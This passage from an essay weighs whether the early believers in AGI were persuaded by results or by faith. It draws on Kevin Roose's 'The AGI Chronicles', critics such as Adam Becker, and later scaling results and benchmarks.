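The physicist and writer Adam Becker also treats AI partly as a myth. Lawfare's review of his book describes fantastical ideas about AI that are much older than any working system. Their age supports the view that the first believers weren't persuaded by results. It is weaker evidence about people like Aaronson, who had heard those ideas for years and changed his mind only when the software improved.

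### Roose's account of the race

For *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026, Roose conducted more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and used unpublished company documents and research memos, according to the publisher's description on NetGalley (2026). The book covers the disagreements that led Anthropic's founders to leave OpenAI, Altman's firing and return, and Google's "frantic attempt to catch up".

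Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) presents the race as driven by feuds, and NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) notes that wealthy technology executives have been fighting over the danger of rogue AI for a decade or more. Roose therefore partly shares Hao's picture of a small group with intense beliefs.

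Unlike the critics, he thinks those beliefs were largely about something real. Kirkus Reviews (2026) quotes him describing the years since 2015 as the period when "the human monopoly on intelligence ended". He also describes the researchers' assumption that a network would have to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word well. In his account, they had a technical idea, tested it at growing expense, and found that it worked better than most people had expected.

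The memos he cites are better evidence of what researchers believed at the time than interviews with people whose laboratories have since succeeded. Because his book is about insiders at three laboratories, it is also unlikely to show how many equally confident people backed ideas that failed.

### The reply from later results

Supporters of the early believers can answer the critics with later results. People who accepted the scaling hypothesis in 2020 expected larger networks to keep gaining new abilities. Models soon did far better on the MATH competition problems than professional forecasters had predicted. By November 2026 the best AI agent could complete many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, though agents had failed at almost all of them a year earlier. Beliefs based only on marketing or faith would have been unlikely to hold up so well when most experts expected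 otherwise.

The believers were more accurate about the direction of progress than about its timing. Sutskever's earliest dates for AGI, 2023 to 2025, passed without a system that could do practically everything a person can. Some of the gains came from better data and training methods rather than larger models.

Later success is weak evidence about why people believed human-level AI was coming. Legg was persuaded partly by a book of Ray Kurzweil's predictions, long before anyone had built a large language model. Every generation of AI researchers has had optimists, and Herbert Simon was as confident in 1960 as anyone at OpenAI in 2020. The optimists of the 2010s get attention now because they turned out to be largely right about scaling, so their judgment looks better than it would if everyone who had made a bold prediction were counted.

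The believers had more than $1 trillion of corporate investment behind them between 2013 and 2023, so their promises helped produce the results that later supported them. But the money could also have led to another failure. The Strategic Computing Initiative also bet on more computing power, and it didn't get machines that could write working programs or solve competition math problems. The believers of the 2010s got such machines, which is a reason to think they were right about the technology as well as good at raising money.
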